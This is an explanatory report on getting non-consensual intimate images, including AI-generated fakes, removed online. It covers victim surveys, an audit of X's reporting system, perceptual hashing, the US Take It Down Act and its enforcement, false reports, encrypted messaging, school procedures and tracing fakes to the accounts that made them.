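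Many victims who do find out don't report the abuse. In the 2023 ten-country survey, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* found that 30.9% of victims had told no one, 14.3% had told somebody but made no report, and 38.8% had reported the abuse to a platform or elsewhere. The rest didn't answer. A system that waits for the victim's report therefore misses at least 45% of victims.

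Not all of the victims surveyed needed a removal service, because the survey covered every kind of image-based sexual abuse, including threats that the offender never carried out. In an earlier study that the survey cites, 73% of victims had asked nobody for help, for reasons that ranged from embarrassment and fear to not being bothered.

### Filing the report

In its guide *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online*, RAINN, a US group that works against sexual violence, advises victims to save evidence before reporting the image to the platform. The victim has to find each copy, choose the right form, explain what happened and wait for a response.

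In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 American victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) about trying to get the images removed. Most of the cases involved real photos, but victims of synthetic NCII often have to use the same reporting forms.

One person's stolen photos appeared on an Instagram account that impersonated them. Instagram's reporting form listed impersonation, harassment and inappropriate content as separate categories, so the person had to guess which one Instagram would take most seriously. Another victim no longer had the photos stolen from their Snapchat account. To report the photos to Google, the victim had to find them on an abusive website and submit screenshots, while worrying that someone might hack Google too.

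Steps that victims took to protect themselves sometimes made it harder to report the abuse. Reddit no longer let one girl report the man threatening her because she had repeatedly blocked and unblocked him. She had also deleted his messages on Discord because they upset her, which left her without the evidence she needed.

Ten of the 13 people said how long they had to keep dealing with reports. For seven, it was between several months and three years. For the other three, who were all under 18 at the time, it was 12 hours or less. Platforms may act faster on images of children, but three cases are too few to tell.

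These 13 people aren't typical. The researchers looked for victims with a lot of experience of reporting and recruited some through an advocacy organisation, so cases that a platform resolved easily are probably under-represented.

### Fifty fake nudes on X

Li Qiwei, who led the interview study, had earlier tested how X handled such reports. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist. They used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that the pictures resembled nobody real, and posted each picture ten times from a set of ten new accounts.

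They reported half of the 50 posts as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules prohibit. They reported the other half as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that requires platforms to remove copied works promptly when the owner complains.

X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, after an average of about 20 hours. It removed none of the 25 images in the other group in three weeks. X temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted the copyright group's images. The five that had posted the other group's images faced no penalty, although X's policy called for permanently suspending anyone who first posts such an image.

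The comparison has fewer than 50 independent cases, because X handled reports in batches and removed all the pictures of the same woman within minutes of each other. If each woman counts once per group, the result is five out of five in one group and none out of five in the other. If the type of report made no difference, a split this complete in this direction would happen by chance once in 252 times, so the gap is still very unlikely to be luck.

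The law alone may not explain the gap. The copyright reports contained a longer statement and a link to an original picture, and X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version. The posts also averaged only about eight views, and X might have responded faster to a complaint about a picture that was spreading. The study covers one platform in one year.

Copyright is also a poor remedy for synthetic NCII. A woman normally owns the copyright in a selfie, but not in a fake that somebody else generated, though she may have a claim if the fake reuses her photo. The invented women in the audit claimed to own the nude pictures, which most victims of a nudify tool couldn't truthfully do. X also forwards a copyright complaint, including the sender's name and street address, to the person who posted the image, which could be dangerous if that person is a violent ex-partner.

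### How platforms recognise copies

Removing one post often leaves other copies up. In trials before the audit, Li and colleagues found that X left a second copy of a reported picture online even when the same account had posted both. One of the interviewed victims filed the same Google form four to six times because the websites kept putting the photos back, sometimes within a day. Every survivor interviewed for a report by the campaign groups Equality Now and SVPA had suffered repeated reposting.

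Hash matching can spare victims some of this work. Software reduces a picture to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures that people have already reported. Some kinds of hash change completely if a single pixel changes. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two pictures look similar. A simple version works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
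2. Compare each square with its neighbour to the right, and write 1 if it is brighter and 0 if it isn't. This gives 64 digits.
3. Count how many of the 64 digits differ between the new picture and a stored one.
4. Treat the two as copies if the count is below a threshold, such as ten.

Resizing a picture changes few of the digits, so the copy still matches. Mirroring it, cropping it heavily or adding a thick border moves the light and dark areas and can change many more. A higher threshold catches more edited copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. If a platform receives 100 million pictures a day, a false-match rate of one in a million would flag 100 unrelated pictures daily. The systems that platforms use are more elaborate but have the same trade-off.

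StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, lets adults create a picture's fingerprint, or hash, on their own phone or computer. The picture never leaves the device, and the service passes only the hash to participating platforms. Facebook's *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (2019) describes an earlier tool for people who feared that someone would post their pictures. Users of that tool had to give Facebook the picture itself.

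Both tools suit a woman who has a nude selfie on her phone and fears that her ex will post it. They are much less useful against synthetic NCII. She can't fingerprint a fake that doesn't exist yet, or one she has heard about but never seen. Even after she gets a copy and submits its fingerprint, the offender can generate another fake from the same photo with almost no effort, and the new one will have a different fingerprint.

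Hash matching is still useful because most people who pass an image on probably don't edit it. Even if it can't stop the person who made the image, it can stop a hundred pupils from posting the same file.

A platform could catch new fakes by matching faces instead. A victim could ask it to compare her face with those in any nude picture uploaded. The platform would have to store her facial data and scan the faces of everyone in the nudes posted there. It would sometimes block pictures of a lookalike, or pictures that the victim wanted to post herself. The scheme should therefore be voluntary for the victim and delete other people's facial data at once.

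### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act has made removal a legal duty. The law also bans knowingly publishing real or synthetic NCII, and this ban took effect when the president signed it on 19 May 2025, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The maximum prison sentence is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three years for an image of a child. Threatening to publish one is also a crime. For synthetic images, these offences apply only if a reasonable person couldn't tell the fake from a real picture, so an image with a large "fake" stamp might not be covered.

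The removal duty began a year later. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, says that platforms must give people a way to request removal and take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The request form on Playboy's site, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, asks for a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that there was no consent, and contact details. The victim doesn't have to own the copyright.

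The duty covers websites, apps and other services that provide a forum for users' content, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary. Email services are exempt. An edited copy may not count as "identical", and the victim would then have to file again. The National Law Review reports that the FTC has advised companies to use hashing to keep removed images from reappearing. The Act leaves similar state laws in place.

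Forty-eight hours is much faster than the months that some victims have waited, but slow compared with the spread of images. Suppose the number of new views halves every 12 hours. Removing an image after two hours would prevent 89% of its views, and removing it after a day would prevent 25%. If the victim takes a day to find it and the platform uses its full 48 hours, removal would prevent less than 2%. The 12-hour figure is invented, though Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. Late removal can still matter a great deal, because a future employer may search for the victim's name years later.

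### Enforcement since May 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, X, Reddit and Discord, to remind them of the duty. 4chan and Telegram weren't on the list, but that doesn't exempt them. The agency also opened a website for complaints, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to use it if a platform hasn't acted after 48 hours.

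The FTC has also warned 12 companies behind nudify tools, without making a formal finding, that they appeared to break the law by offering victims no way to request removal. A removal form on a nudify site would help few victims, since the customer has usually saved the image already. But the duty to offer one lets the FTC fine tool suppliers without tracing what any one customer did. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, an article by the campaign group NCOSE, reports the first seizures of web domains under the Act.

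Repeating the X audit with invented women, but filing the requests under the new Act, would show how quickly platforms remove images, which letters and seizures don't show. The interviews with victims can't show whether the Act works, because the researchers finished them nine months before the duty began, and the incidents dated from 2011 to 2024.

The interviews in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) do show problems that a deadline doesn't solve. Li, one of the interviewees, said that "the law still leaves survivors doing the work". Survivors have to search for the images, document them, file the requests and start again when a copy appears on another site. Several interviewees wanted trained staff to take this over. The researchers also suggest a single form that goes to many platforms at once, like the application American students can send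 to several universities.

### False reports

Anyone can claim to be the person in a picture, or to have never agreed to it, and a platform can't tell from the picture whether the person in it consented, as the Integrity Institute points out. Someone could therefore use the Act to remove a sex worker's adverts or an embarrassing news photo.

The penalties encourage platforms to remove images without checking whether reports are valid. If a platform thinks a report has only a 5% chance of being valid, and expects a $53,088 fine for each valid report it ignores, leaving the picture up costs it about $2,650 on average (0.05 × $53,088), and few pictures are worth that much to a platform. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and, unlike copyright law, gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to object.

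At least one platform has already removed too much. After Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, Tumblr banned all nudity. One of the interviewed victims had spent years trying to get her images off the site, and the ban finally removed them. It also removed the work of people who had chosen to post nude pictures of themselves.

A platform could reduce the damage by hiding a reported picture at once and deciding afterwards whether to delete it. It can restore the picture a day or two later if the report was false, but it can't make people forget a real victim's image. One participant proposed that victims sign a sworn statement and that the person who posted the image get a chance to respond. Platforms could also stop acting automatically on reports from people who have filed false ones. Hiding a news photo for two days can still be serious just before an election, so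 staff should first check reports about news coverage of public figures.

Disputes over synthetic NCII should often be simpler, because someone who has generated a nude of a colleague will rarely have evidence that she agreed. A person who posts a real nude, by contrast, may honestly believe that the person shown had agreed to publication.

### Encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message, so the company that carries it can't search for copies of an image. Critics worry that a removal duty might push companies to weaken encryption. The Act doesn't expressly exempt encrypted services, and how it applies to them is unclear.

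Companies could instead check pictures on the user's phone against a list of known images before encrypting them. This would catch some forwarded copies but miss newly generated fakes, which wouldn't be on the list. Every phone would also contain software that checks private pictures against a list somebody else controls, and a government could demand additions to it. For synthetic NCII, the benefit seems far too small to justify that much surveillance.

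Recipients can report a picture by sending it to the messaging company. This doesn't weaken anyone's encryption, because their phones have already decrypted the picture. Some messaging systems also attach a sealed code to each message, which lets the company verify that the reported account sent it. The company can then act against that account, though it can't delete copies that people have saved.

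### Where the images go

Removal systems work best on public posts, but the offenders Flynn and colleagues interviewed usually sent images privately. The table compares the places an image may go.

| Where the image goes | What a removal request can achieve | Who could act sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Public post | The platform removes it and identical copies | The platform, if it hides the post during review |
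| Direct message to family or friends | The platform may delete the message, but not saved copies | The recipient |
| Encrypted group chat | Little, unless someone in the group reports it | Any member, or the person who runs the group |
| Pupils' phones at school | Little, once pupils have saved it | Staff, or a pupil who tells them |
| A workplace's internal chat | Probably nothing under the Act, which covers services open to the public | The employer |
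| Nowhere, because the maker keeps it | Nothing | Nobody, unless someone finds it |

### Reports from recipients

A valid request under the Act has to come from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them. Many platforms also accept ordinary reports from others, and Facebook said in 2019 that anyone could report NCII. Those reports don't trigger the 48-hour deadline.

An image often has many recipients, and they usually see it before the victim does. If each of 30 people in a group chat has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 96%. At 2% each, it is 45%. People in a group influence each other, so the true figures could be much lower, but making it easier to report could plausibly have a large effect. The report button should be on the image, and the group shouldn't learn who pressed it.

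This intrudes on the victim's privacy. A moderator may look at an intimate picture of her before she knows it exists, and the platform then has to decide whether to tell her. The platform should show the picture to as few staff as possible and blur it when they don't need the details.

### Action against the account

Removing a file doesn't stop the person who posted it from posting another. For synthetic NCII, it is often better to act against the account, because the poster can make a new picture in seconds but would have to regain followers and rejoin group chats from a new account. In the interview study, Instagram disabled the impersonator's account for only three days.

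A platform could stop an account from posting pictures while it reviews a credible report, and close the account if the review confirms the abuse. When X's own chatbot, Grok, has posted the image from its account, X would need to act against the user who requested the image.

Banned people can open new accounts. To stop them, a platform would have to link accounts through phone numbers, devices or identity documents, which also makes anonymous users easier to identify. Some of those users are victims, who may prefer not to report abuse from their main account. Moderators can also lock out victims by mistake. After a girl reported a man who had offered her money for sexual images, Discord moderators locked her out for several days for "teen self-endangerment". Moderators should therefore check who sent what before closing an account.

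### Schools and workplaces

Within a day, a school can reach most of the people who have a picture, which no platform can do if the picture is in private chats. But several victims who went to schools or the police found that staff knew little about online abuse and cared more about punishing the offender than about stopping the image from spreading.

A school should decide in advance who takes reports and what that person does in the first hour. Staff should tell pupils to stop sharing the image, support the pupil it shows, and take legal advice on preserving evidence. They shouldn't ask anyone to forward or screenshot it, because a sexual image of a pupil is child sexual abuse material. A written note of who received it, when and on which app may be enough for the platform or the police to begin their work.

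Any of this can expose the victim further. Searching phones reveals other pupils' private lives, and a disciplinary file is a lasting record of what happened to her. Telling parents may be necessary, but some young victims reported only to platforms because their parents were strict or religious, or because reporting elsewhere would have revealed that they were gay. One wished she could talk to an adult who had no connection to her parents. Promising secrecy that the school can't keep would make things worse, so staff should explain at the start whom they must tell.

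Employers could use a similar procedure, with one named person outside the victim's team. They can also delete an image from the company's chat system without waiting for an outside platform to act.

### Tracing an image to its maker

A victim often suspects who made an image but can't prove it. One woman in the interview study received abuse from anonymous Instagram accounts. Her lawyer needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to learn who ran them, and few victims can afford that much legal work.

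The company that runs an image generator could help trace a fake to the account that made it by storing a fingerprint of each picture, the account number and the time. When police brought it a fake, it could look for a match and disclose the account under a court order. Storage is no obstacle, because at about 64 bytes each, the records for the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days would take up roughly 300 megabytes.

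Companies' records have already led to arrests. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, sometimes after X reported them to the US clearing house for such cases. xAI has also sued a user.

Records help only if the image came from a service that keeps them. A model run on someone's own computer doesn't send records to anyone, and the operators of an anonymous nudify site may ignore a court order. But if a customer signed in through Google or paid by card or PayPal, those companies may be able to identify the customer even if the operators won't.

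A match identifies the account that made the picture, but someone else may have been using that account, and a perceptual hash can match the wrong picture. Investigators should compare the two images before they accuse anybody, so the company has to keep the picture for a while or be able to recreate it.

Such records would cover every customer, including people who make lawful sexual images and would be badly hurt by a leak. Storing fingerprints instead of pictures reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because anyone who already has a picture could use a leaked list to find out who made it. Deleting records after 90 days would limit the damage, but the record would be gone by the time a victim discovered the image in the fourth month. A company could keep a record longer once somebody reports the picture, and delete the rest on schedule.
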